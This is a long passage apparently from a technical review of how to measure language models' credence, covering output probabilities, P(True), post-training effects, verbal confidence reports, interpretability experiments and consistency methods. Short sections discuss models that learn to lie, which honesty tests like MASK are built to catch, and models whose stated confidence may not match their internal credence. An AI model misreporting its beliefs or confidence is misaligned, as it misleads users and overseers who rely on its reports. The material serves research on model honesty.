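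Hofweber and colleagues exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure" and "I doubt that" from their measure of credence because they regard them as comments on the model's own state. On their view, "I am quite sure that he did" amounts to "he did, and I am quite sure of it", and only the first half is assent. They also want to compare a model's expressions of certainty with its credence, which would be partly circular if those expressions helped determine the credence.

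The first argument works for "I am quite sure that he did", because anyone who says this has also said that he did. It doesn't work for "probably", because removing the comment leaves no plain assertion that could count as assent. The second argument is a good reason to keep the two quantities apart, but it doesn't show that the remaining one measures strength of belief. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.08, "no" 0.02 and "unlikely" 0.90, then leaving out "unlikely" and rescaling gives a credence of 0.80 in a claim that the model would call unlikely 90% of the time.

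Keeling and Street are right about such a case, but their argument matters much less when hedges are rare. Suppose a hedge can count as anything from a full denial to a full affirmation. In the worked example, treating "probably" as a denial gives a credence of 0.70/0.96, or 0.73, and treating it as an affirmation gives 0.76/0.96, or 0.79. How the hedge is counted therefore changes the credence by at most about six percentage points. A researcher can always calculate this range and report it with the credence.

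Researchers can also combine the two scales by taking a weighted average. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) has a model state its confidence as one of ten digits, and weights each level of confidence by the probability of its digit. The same approach gives 0.77 in the worked example if "probably" conveys a confidence of 0.7, but someone has to choose that number. An average also gives the same result for a model split evenly between "certainly" and "certainly not" as for one that always says "fifty-fifty". Katz avoids this by keeping the probability of every point on a rating scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 9. Those probabilities tended to be more spread out for ambiguous items than for easy ones.

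### Revealed belief and lying

Hofweber and colleagues accept that their method captures only what they call "revealed belief", the belief a model expresses in its answers to questions. The method fails for a model that has learned to lie. If such a model is asked whether a proposition is true and puts 0.95 of the probability on "No", the formula gives a credence of 0.05, whatever the model believes.

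This limits the method's use in testing honesty. If a tester inferred a model's belief from the same question it answered dishonestly, every lie would look like a sincere error. A test like MASK avoids this by asking the model again in neutral terms. Output probabilities could refine such a test by giving a degree of belief instead of a yes or no, but only if the model answered the neutral question sincerely. Hofweber and colleagues think that making sense of lying requires an account of belief that does not depend on the text a model produces, and are unsure whether one is possible.

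### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, ran the best-known experiments with this kind of reading in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They first tested multiple-choice questions, and the large models gave well-calibrated probabilities when the prompt listed the options and the model had only to pick a letter. Using letters avoids surface form competition, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" no longer compete. The wording of the options still mattered, since replacing one of them with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

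Next they showed the models a question with a single proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability of "(A)" P(True). When the proposed answers came from existing tests, half right and half wrong, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. They then had the models judge their own answers in trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and guessing the last word of a passage.

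Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones, so the values near 0.5 already contained much of the information needed to tell them apart. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than answers in general, and this difference was larger for larger models.

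Kadavath and colleagues took such results to mean that P(True) indicates whether a model believes an answer. But the same network gave different figures with and without examples, and good calibration doesn't show which figure is the model's credence. The examples came from the test itself, so they may have improved calibration partly by showing the model how often a proposed answer is correct.

Later results have been less encouraging. Müller and colleagues included P(True) in a comparison that used 685,000 long answers from post-trained models to science and mathematics questions. Many of the models gave nearly every answer a P(True) close to 1, and these values had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were right. The reasons are how researchers word the question and how post-training changes the probabilities.

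### The wording of the question

Keeling and Street's last objection applies to every bridge principle. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although both questions concern the same proposition. There is no good reason for a principle to rely on one wording rather than the other.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares two wordings of a true-or-false prompt on a set of school science questions. The calibration error differed far more between models than between wordings. It was 0.32 with one wording and 0.34 with the other for a version of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.08 and 0.06 for a small model called Phi-2. These figures are averages, so they could hide larger changes in individual credences. If a new wording raised some credences by ten points and lowered others by ten, the calibration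 error might hardly change.

Changing who appears to have given the answer has a much larger effect. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed one option from a multiple-choice question in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model whether that answer was correct. P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference ranged from 7 points for Qwen3-30B to 31 for Gemma 3 4B, and was about 8 for GPT-5.2.

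The researchers tried all four options in turn, so for each question, at least three of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have ranked first. The figure rose because the model appeared to have written the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had remarked that their models had no explicit way to tell their own words from anyone else's. The chat format provides one by marking which words belong to the assistant.

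Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting every answer as the user's, because this improves calibration. That is sensible if the goal is useful figures, but it doesn't show that the lower figure is the model's credence. If a model has a single credence in the proposition, at most one of the two figures can be right. Otherwise, the credence changes with the prompt, and it makes no sense to ask for a model's credence in a proposition without naming a context.

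Some of the distortion has a consistent direction. The four options exclude one another, so confidence in them should total 100%. Across P(True) and two kinds of reported confidence, the average totals ran from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* attributes such inflation to suggestibility, a tendency to affirm whatever answer the prompt contains. Its remedy is to compute P(True) for the answer *a* and for several wrong alternatives *d*, and then to compare them:

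$$\text{NormP}(a) = \frac{e^{P(a)/\tau}}{e^{P(a)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{P(d_k)/\tau}}$$

Suppose P(True) is 0.9 for Fincher, 0.7 for Tarantino and 0.6 for Coppola. The formula gives Fincher 0.84 if *τ* is 0.1 and 0.39 if *τ* is 1. It removes a bias that all three answers share, but the result depends heavily on *τ*, which the researcher has to choose for each model.

Another response is to ask the question in many wordings and average the results. Keeling and Street mention something similar and say that it would need a separate justification. Averaging is partly justified if different wordings raise and lower the measured confidence at random, because it then brings the result closer to what the readings have in common. But it cannot remove a bias that every wording shares, such as a tendency to say yes. People's stated confidence also varies with the wording of a question, which does not show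 that they have no credences.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured how post-training affects calibration. They compared six base models with the assistants made from them, using four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They took the confidence in each option either from the probability of its letter or from P(True). The table gives the expected calibration errors, with the assistants running in their usual chat format.

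| Model | Letter, base | Letter, assistant | P(True), base | P(True), assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Every assistant was worse calibrated than its base model, though it answered more questions correctly. To separate the effects of the training and the chat format, the researchers also ran the assistants without the format. For the answer letters, the average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the assistants without the chat format and 0.22 with it, so the training accounted for most of the increase. Gemma 3 4B's error of 0.65 on P(True) is close to the 0.75 that a model would get by calling all four options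 true with complete certainty.

A model can have a low calibration error even when its probabilities carry little information. The base version of Gemma 3 4B has the smallest error in the table, 0.02, but its Brier score is 0.188. Because one option in four is correct, assigning 0.25 to every option would give the same score. Like Ann's daily forecast of a 30% chance of rain, this model's probabilities are well calibrated but almost uninformative. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B has a similar calibration error but a Brier score of 0.099, so its probabilities do distinguish right options from wrong ones.

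Part of the explanation lies in what each kind of training rewards. In pretraining, a model does best if its probability for a token matches how often that token comes next. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the answers a model gives. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the answer is "yes", earns a point for a correct answer, and says "yes" with probability *q*. Its expected reward is

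$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q)$$

which is greatest when *q* is 1. The model should say "yes" every time, though it is only 60% confident. The output probability then shows what the model will do, and no longer how sure it is. Actual post-training rewards many things besides correct answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the scoring models used in it favour confident responses whether or not they are right.

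Kadavath and colleagues had hoped that this damage could be undone. An assistant trained from their base models looked badly calibrated, but they found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three tests. At that temperature, the credence of 0.78 in the worked example would fall to 0.66. Müller and colleagues, who are more pessimistic, distinguish overconfidence, in which the figures are too high, from polarisation, in which nearly all the probability goes to one answer on every question. Most of the post-trained model families they tested, except Mistral's, showed polarisation. They argue that no later correction can restore information that the probabilities have lost.

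Whether the information has been lost depends on the order of the probabilities, not on how close they are to 1. In a two-way choice, a temperature of 5 turns probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 into 0.80 and 0.91. This correction works if the answers with the higher probability are right more often, and otherwise achieves nothing.

Poor calibration does not by itself show that output probabilities fail to measure credence, because the assistants might simply be overconfident. The argument about rewards is more worrying, since it gives a reason why output probabilities would differ from credences. It also creates a problem for Hofweber and colleagues. They think that base models generally have no beliefs, because they are trained to predict text and not to be truthful, whereas models fine-tuned for truthfulness may well have them. On their view, the models more likely to have credences are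 therefore the ones whose output probabilities fine-tuning has distorted most. A base model's probabilities have a different weakness, since they may reflect how often people say something. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say.

### Reading the probabilities after a chain of reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the final probability means. If the reasoning ends with "so the director must have been David Fincher", the answer "Fincher" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was bad. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect "implicit answer conditioning". They studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, the model answered 3 inches when the correct measurement was 2. Its probability for 3 rose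 sharply as the reasoning settled on that number, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning.

Across four sets of questions, reasoning usually made the models more accurate, but it made the probabilities of their answers less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer chains of reasoning tended to go with lower confidence, so length was not the cause. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer was correct, and taking the normalised probability of "yes", gave mixed results. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for text. After reasoning, models were more confident in the option they chose, and the increase was larger when they were wrong.

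The effect varies by model. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and then gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options while reasoning, and their final probabilities stayed spread out and were at least roughly as well calibrated as those of the base models. Welch and colleagues found that the probabilities got worse in a reasoning model from the Qwen3 family, but this does not necessarily conflict with the Qwen3 result above. Their model worked with images, and they measured how well the probabilities ranked answers, which can get worse even when calibration does not.

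A rise in confidence after reasoning is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who has just worked out a sum has good reason to be surer of the answer than before. *CALIBER* (2026) accordingly treats confidence before and after reasoning as estimates of two different things: whether the model is likely to solve the problem, and whether the answer it has reached is correct. The trouble with a reading taken at the final answer is that it may be neither. It gives the probability of the answer *a* given the question *x* and one particular chain of reasoning *r*. The probability given the question alone is an average over all the chains that the model might have written:

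$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose that seven in ten of a model's reasoning chains end in "yes" and three end in "no", and that the model then gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer the chain reached. After a single chain that ends in "yes", the measured probability of "yes" is 0.99. The average over all chains is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, which is almost exactly the share of chains that end in "yes".

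## Credence from the model's own report

The most direct way to find out how sure a model is of a proposition is to ask it. A reply such as "75%" already refers to the proposition, so researchers don't need a bridge principle to get from tokens to a credence. The method also works on chatbots whose makers hide the output probabilities. But the model produces this reply by predicting tokens too, so the reply might depend on how sure the model is, or only on what people usually write after the word "confidence".

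### Ways of asking

The simplest way to ask is to state the proposition in the question. Keeling and Street give the example "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" More often, researchers have the model answer a question and then rate its confidence in the answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared several ways of requesting this rating. The table shows ChatGPT's expected calibration errors on trivia questions and science exam questions.

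| What the researchers asked for | Trivia | Science |
|---|---|---|
| An answer and one number together | 0.068 | 0.234 |
| An answer, then one number in a later turn | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Reasoning and an answer, then one number in a later turn | 0.110 | 0.323 |
| Four guesses, each with a number | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| An answer and a phrase such as "likely", converted using a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 |
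| An answer and a phrase, converted using an answer key | 0.058 | 0.064 |
| No rating: how often ten sampled answers agreed | 0.140 | 0.256 |

Most of these formats return one figure, for the answer the model has given. Asking for four guesses also shows how the model divides its confidence among rival answers, although the figures can add up to more than 100%. When the model expresses its confidence as a phrase, researchers have to convert the phrase to a number before they can score it. Tian and colleagues first used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase conveys. They also tried replacing each phrase with the share of answers that were right when ChatGPT used it. That lowered the error, but, as with rescaling Cara's forecasts, the number reflects a track record rather than what the phrase conveyed.

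The four-guess format did well on the science questions mainly because it changed the overall level of the model's stated confidence. Temperature scaling removed most of the gap between the formats, leaving an error of 0.084 for the single number and 0.051 for the four guesses. The two formats also ranked answers about equally well.

Researchers first trained models to give such reports. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 additions and subtractions and tested it on other arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, its reports had a better Brier score (0.220) than the probability it assigned to its answer (0.374) or a constant figure used for every question (0.341). On multiplication and division, the reports scored 0.155, slightly worse than the constant and clearly worse than the answer's probability (0.104). When the reports were words instead of numbers, meaningless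 names worked slightly better than words such as "lowest" and "highest". GPT-3 had apparently learned to match labels to its success rates, with little help from its earlier training on the words.

Tian and colleagues showed that models trained as assistants could give useful reports without such extra training. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for confidence measured by agreement among its answers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested five models on a wider range of tasks and found the reports less useful. Most reports were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but on one set of school mathematics problems the models were right much less often than they reported. In one comparison, the reports had an AUROC of 0.522 and methods with access to the model's internals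 had 0.605, so neither was much use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Xiong and colleagues also had models rate each step of their reasoning and multiplied the ratings. Five steps rated 95% each give an overall confidence of 77%, so the figure depends partly on how many steps the model uses. Another format shows the model its answer in a fresh conversation, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

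A model that reports its confidence in phrases must also match each phrase to the strength of the evidence. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested this ability with controlled stories and found it limited and not robust. A badly chosen phrase could therefore come from a poor grasp of the vocabulary, even if the model's confidence was appropriate.

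### Chance in a single report

Keeling and Street object that a model's report is sampled at random, so the model might answer "95%" on one occasion and "80%" on the next. They argue that even if the model has a credence, chance determines whether it reports that credence correctly, so a single report cannot directly indicate what the credence is.

They also consider the reply that one can ask the question 100 times and look at the distribution of reports. If "95%" is the most common report and nearly all the others lie between 93% and 97%, it seems reasonable to infer a credence of about 0.95. People also tend to name a figure near their credence, though not always the same one.

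A model's reports vary partly by chance, as do readings from many good instruments, and their usefulness depends on the size of that variation. If repeated reports have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 25 independent reports has a standard deviation of 0.02. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model assess the same answer several times. Its reports varied little for most answers, though they had trained it to report its confidence. If the model is open and the rating is a single token, researchers don't need to repeat the question, because a single run gives the probability of every possible rating.

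Averaging repeated reports, like averaging over different wordings, does not remove an error they all share. If a model tends to output "95%" regardless of the proposition, a hundred repetitions will show only that this tendency is strong.

Keeling and Street accept the reply only if the researcher uses sampling settings that don't distort the distribution and there is some mechanism by which the credence shapes the reports. They knew of no account of such a mechanism.

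### Tracing a report inside Gemma

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the mechanism behind verbal confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Their main prompt shows the model a trivia question and the answer it gave earlier, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with "Confidence:".

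The model might compute its rating only at the prompt's final colon, from the question and answer. Or it might assess the answer as soon as it ends, store the result and retrieve it when the prompt asks for a rating. The line break after the answer is a good place to test which happens, because this kind of model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Its activations at the line break therefore cannot depend on the request for a rating.

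Their first technique was steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly, averaged the activations separately for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", and used the difference between the two averages as the pattern. Because all 50 answers were correct, the pattern could not reflect a difference between right and wrong answers. Adding it at the line break raised the reported confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but mostly in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the token just before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the answer's first word.

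In the patching experiment, the researchers took answers that Gemma had rated highly and replaced each answer's tokens with an uninformative average. Gemma's confidence reports dropped to the lowest rating. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, leaving the other changes in place. In layer 25 this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, whereas restoring the next token recovered none.

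Kumaran and colleagues swapped the line break's activations between questions to test whether they carried an assessment of the answer or only its content. Reported confidence fell when a question with a high rating received activations from one with a low rating, and rose when the swap was reversed. These shifts were much larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which controlled for the disruption that any swap causes.

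Finally, they stopped particular tokens from drawing information from others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control condition. Stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect earlier, in layers 22 to 28. The information thus seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the report.

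With the longer prompt, half of the ratings changed when no later token could draw on the last token of the answer. When only the line break could do so, 20% still changed, so storage and retrieval is not the only route. Kumaran and colleagues consider it the main one in the cases they studied, but allow that others may contribute.

### Where the signal comes from and how accurate it is

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal only summarizes the output probabilities, which would make the reported confidence an indirect measure of them. They tried to predict the reported confidence from six measures of the answer's token log-probabilities, including their average and minimum. Together, the six measures explained 10% of the variance in the reported confidence, and adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers infer that the model evaluates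 how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that generated the answer.

These experiments are good evidence that Gemma's reports have an internal source. The source depends on the answer and exists before any request for a rating, and changing it changes the report. This counts against the idea that the reported rating is a stock phrase, and it supplies part of the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing. The main results also held for a smaller Qwen model and, with some differences, for the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, disrupting the line break had no effect, apparently because the chain of reasoning held copies of the same information.

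It is less clear whether the source is a credence. The prompt's opening line tells the model that it will see an answer it gave before. That line might itself trigger an assessment, so the experiments don't show that Gemma assesses every answer it gives. They also used only the model's own answers, so they don't show whether the signal would fall, as a credence should, if Tarantino's name replaced Fincher's.

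A report that comes from an internal source is not necessarily accurate. Gemma's ratings predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.71. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which explained little of the ratings, did slightly better, at 0.75. The ratings also depended on the layout of the prompt. When the instructions came at the start and Gemma gave its answer and rating together, the ratings correlated at only 0.63 with the ones it gave later for the same answers. Kumaran and colleagues always took the most probable reply, so random sampling cannot explain the difference.

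### Information that the report leaves out

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that a model's activations can predict its accuracy much better than its reports do. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right. They then trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. In one Qwen model, the probe's output had a 0.80 correlation with the model's accuracy.

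They trained another probe to predict the model's answer when it is asked only to rate its chances of solving a problem. Each probe reads a particular direction in the activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the direction that best predicted the model's accuracy and the one that best predicted its report stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the two had almost nothing in common.

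Miao and Ungar also compared the difference in average activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the two differences were somewhat aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they took the activations at the end of the prompt, which told the model to give its rating first. At that point the model had not yet reasoned about the problem, and the difference between the two conditions was the task it had been asked to do.

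To close the gap, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly, then steered the model until its average reported confidence matched the estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. They believe the models encode how likely they are to be right but don't report it accurately.

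The results support a weaker conclusion, because the probe learned to predict accuracy from a record of right and wrong answers, and the model might not use the information the probe found as its confidence. A doctor's handwriting might get worse on the cases she is likely to misdiagnose. A statistician could use this to predict her errors, even if the doctor felt no doubt and was sincere when she said she was sure. Likewise, a model's reports can omit information about its accuracy without misstating its credence. After the steering, the reports express the probe's estimate, which makes them more useful but doesn't show that they are more sincere.

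This also reconciles the results with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a report can have an internal source even if the model contains better evidence about its accuracy elsewhere. The two teams also used different tasks: Gemma rated an answer in its context, while the smaller models estimated their chances of solving a problem they had not attempted. That estimate is closer to P(IK) than to a credence in any particular answer.

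### An attempt to train the missing information into the report

If the model has the information, training might teach it to report it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B with a preregistered method and success criteria. Before training, 97.7% of the model's reports were at or near the maximum, and their AUROC was 0.554. A measure of how spread out the output probabilities were had an AUROC of 0.701, and the best probe reached 0.837.

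Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target for each question, from 5% if none of the ten was right to 95% if all were. Cacioli then trained the model only on questions whose most common answer was correct, so that it would not learn false answers. After training, the model's AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets, so the model was trained almost entirely on high ones and learned to output "95%" every time.

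When Cacioli dropped the filter, which was not part of the registered plan, the AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501. But the successful model almost always reported a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%. It had learned to separate likely answers from unlikely ones but not to express degrees of confidence, and its accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points lower than before.

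The targets counted the model's correct answers, which requires an answer key, although the title suggests they measured agreement among its answers. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, the target was 5% even though the answers agreed perfectly. This kind of training teaches a model to predict when it will be right, and that prediction may differ from how firmly it holds an answer.

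### Rewarding calibrated reports

Reinforcement learning can reward a good report directly, without giving the model a target figure to copy. Damani and colleagues have the model reason, give an answer and then state a confidence *q*. If *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward works out as

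$$E[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

Whatever answer it gives, the model maximizes its average reward by reporting *q* = *p*, which yields *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. Under the Brier penalty alone, it could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, this strategy receives 0, whereas an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, reported with 60% confidence, receives 0.36 on average.

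The reward is also equivalent to a series of bets. Suppose a user sets a confidence target *t*, and a right answer earns 1 − *t* points, a wrong answer loses *t*, and declining to answer earns nothing. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. A model that reports 70% confidence is in effect agreeing to answer at every target up to 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which trains models to answer or decline at a target the user chooses, proves that Damani and colleagues' reward is twice the score added up over all targets.

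Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, many of which lacked some of the text needed to answer them. They compared the resulting model with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. They also compared it with two methods of judging the ordinary model's answers, one using a separate language model trained as a classifier and the other using a probe on the ordinary model's activations.

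| Source of the confidence figure | ECE, same kind of question | AUROC, same kind | ECE, six other question sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Reports after training with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy, from 63.0% to 62.1%. It improved calibration more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty did. The ordinary model had a calibration error of 0.34 even when told to analyse its uncertainty, while the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

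Such training doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several lightly tuned attempts to use a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. In the longest run, the average reported confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Supervised training from the same starting point, which distilled information from the model's activations into its reports, reduced calibration error to 0.031. One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can only reward reports the model gives, and a model that nearly always reports confidence above 90% gives few lower reports to reward.

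### Better self-report or a useful output?

The reward depends only on the report and on whether the answer was right. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in its answers to a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. Training will push its reports towards 60%. The model's credence might fall to 0.6, in which case the reports are sincere. Or the model might learn to say "60%" about such questions while its credence stays at 0.9. Both earn the same reward, so researchers cannot tell from the reward which has happened.

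The results on other question sets are the best evidence that training improves self-report. The trained model's reports had an AUROC of 0.68 on these sets, well above the separate classifier's 0.58, whereas a model that had only learned which of its training questions were hard should have done poorly. Damani and colleagues suggest that the reports may draw on the same internal representations that the model uses to find its answers. In mathematics, however, the classifier was better at distinguishing the model's right solutions from its wrong ones. On the kinds of problem used in training, it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the model's own reports, and both had a calibration error of 0.10.

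Training can also reduce a model's overconfidence without much improving how well its reported confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which proposes training confidence separately from reasoning, tests Damani and colleagues' method. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, calibration error fell from 0.665 to 0.134 after training, but AUROC, which measures this separation, hardly changed, from 0.612 to 0.621. On an easier set of problems, AUROC rose from 0.566 to 0.782.

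Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence reports were consistent with each other. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. The total should not exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on the kind of question used in training but often higher on other kinds, though less so than after ordinary training. Credences can be incoherent too, but it is hard to see why learning to report them sincerely would make the reports coherent on some subjects and not on others. A better test would be whether the reports predict the model's behavior, such as when it declines to answer.

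Later methods differ in how much they rely on the model's report. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states while reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that putting confidence into words has drawbacks for training. It replaces the model's report with a number computed inside the network, which may well be better calibrated.

All of these methods train confidence to match correctness. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead counts a statement as faithful if the certainty it expresses matches how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. This standard can be applied without knowing the correct answers. Under it, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should sound certain, whereas Damani and colleagues' reward would train it to sound doubtful.

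## Credence from agreement among repeated answers

A model that answers "Fincher" every time someone asks who directed *Fight Club* seems more confident than one whose answer keeps changing. To make a consistency-based estimate of confidence, a researcher asks a model the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how far they agree. The method relies on the same randomness that makes a single confidence report unreliable. It assumes, as Geng and colleagues describe it, that a lack of confidence goes with varied answers.

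### Share and spread

Keeling and Street imagine 100 trials in which a model answers "David Fincher" 40 times, "Sofia Coppola" 35 times and "Quentin Tarantino" 25 times. The simplest estimate of the model's credence that Fincher directed the film is his share of the answers, 0.40. A researcher can also measure how spread out the answers are, using entropy. If *p* is the share of each answer, the entropy is

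$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 1.08$$

in units called nats. Three answers can have an entropy of at most 1.10, which they reach when they are equally common, so these answers are almost as spread out as three can be.

Only the share could be a credence that Fincher directed the film, because it applies to that proposition, while the entropy applies to the question as a whole. If Fincher and Tarantino swapped totals, Fincher's share would fall to 0.25, but the entropy would stay at 1.08. If Tarantino had 60 answers and Coppola none, the entropy would fall to 0.67, but Fincher's share would still be 0.40. A user can still treat high entropy as a warning that a question is doubtful.

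The shares of rival answers always add up to 1, whereas the P(True) figures for rival options often total far more. The shares add up because each answer goes into only one group, so even a model that answered at random would have coherent shares. Shares may still be incoherent between questions. A model that names Fincher in 40 of 100 trials might say "yes" in 90 of 100 when asked whether he directed the film.

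Keeling and Street point out that for one-token answers, the share of trials that give each answer approaches its output probability as the number of trials grows. For a yes-or-no question, repeated sampling is therefore a slow way to estimate probabilities that a single run gives exactly. A share of 0.40 has a standard error of about 0.05 after 100 trials and 0.15 after ten. Repetition is more useful when the output probabilities are hidden or when the model can word its answer in many ways. It also helps when the model reasons before answering, because the share then estimates the answer's average probability over all the chains of reasoning the model might have written.

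### SelfCheckGPT

Agreement is harder to measure in long answers, which rarely repeat each other word for word. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed a method that needs only a model's text. It generates a main answer at a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose the most probable text, and then 20 more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. For each sentence in the main answer, a language model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 samples support a sentence and five do not, it scores 0.25. A higher score suggests that the model made the sentence up.

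Four other versions replace this judge. One measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample, one whether the samples lead to the same answers to multiple-choice questions about it, one how rare its words are in the samples, and one whether a classifier finds a contradiction between the sentence and the samples.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a method can flag most of the false sentences without flagging many true ones. Flagging sentences at random would score 73.0. The version of their method that uses a language model as judge scored 93.4, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5. Finding the accurate sentences was harder. The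 same version scored 67.1 on that task, where random choice would score 27.0.

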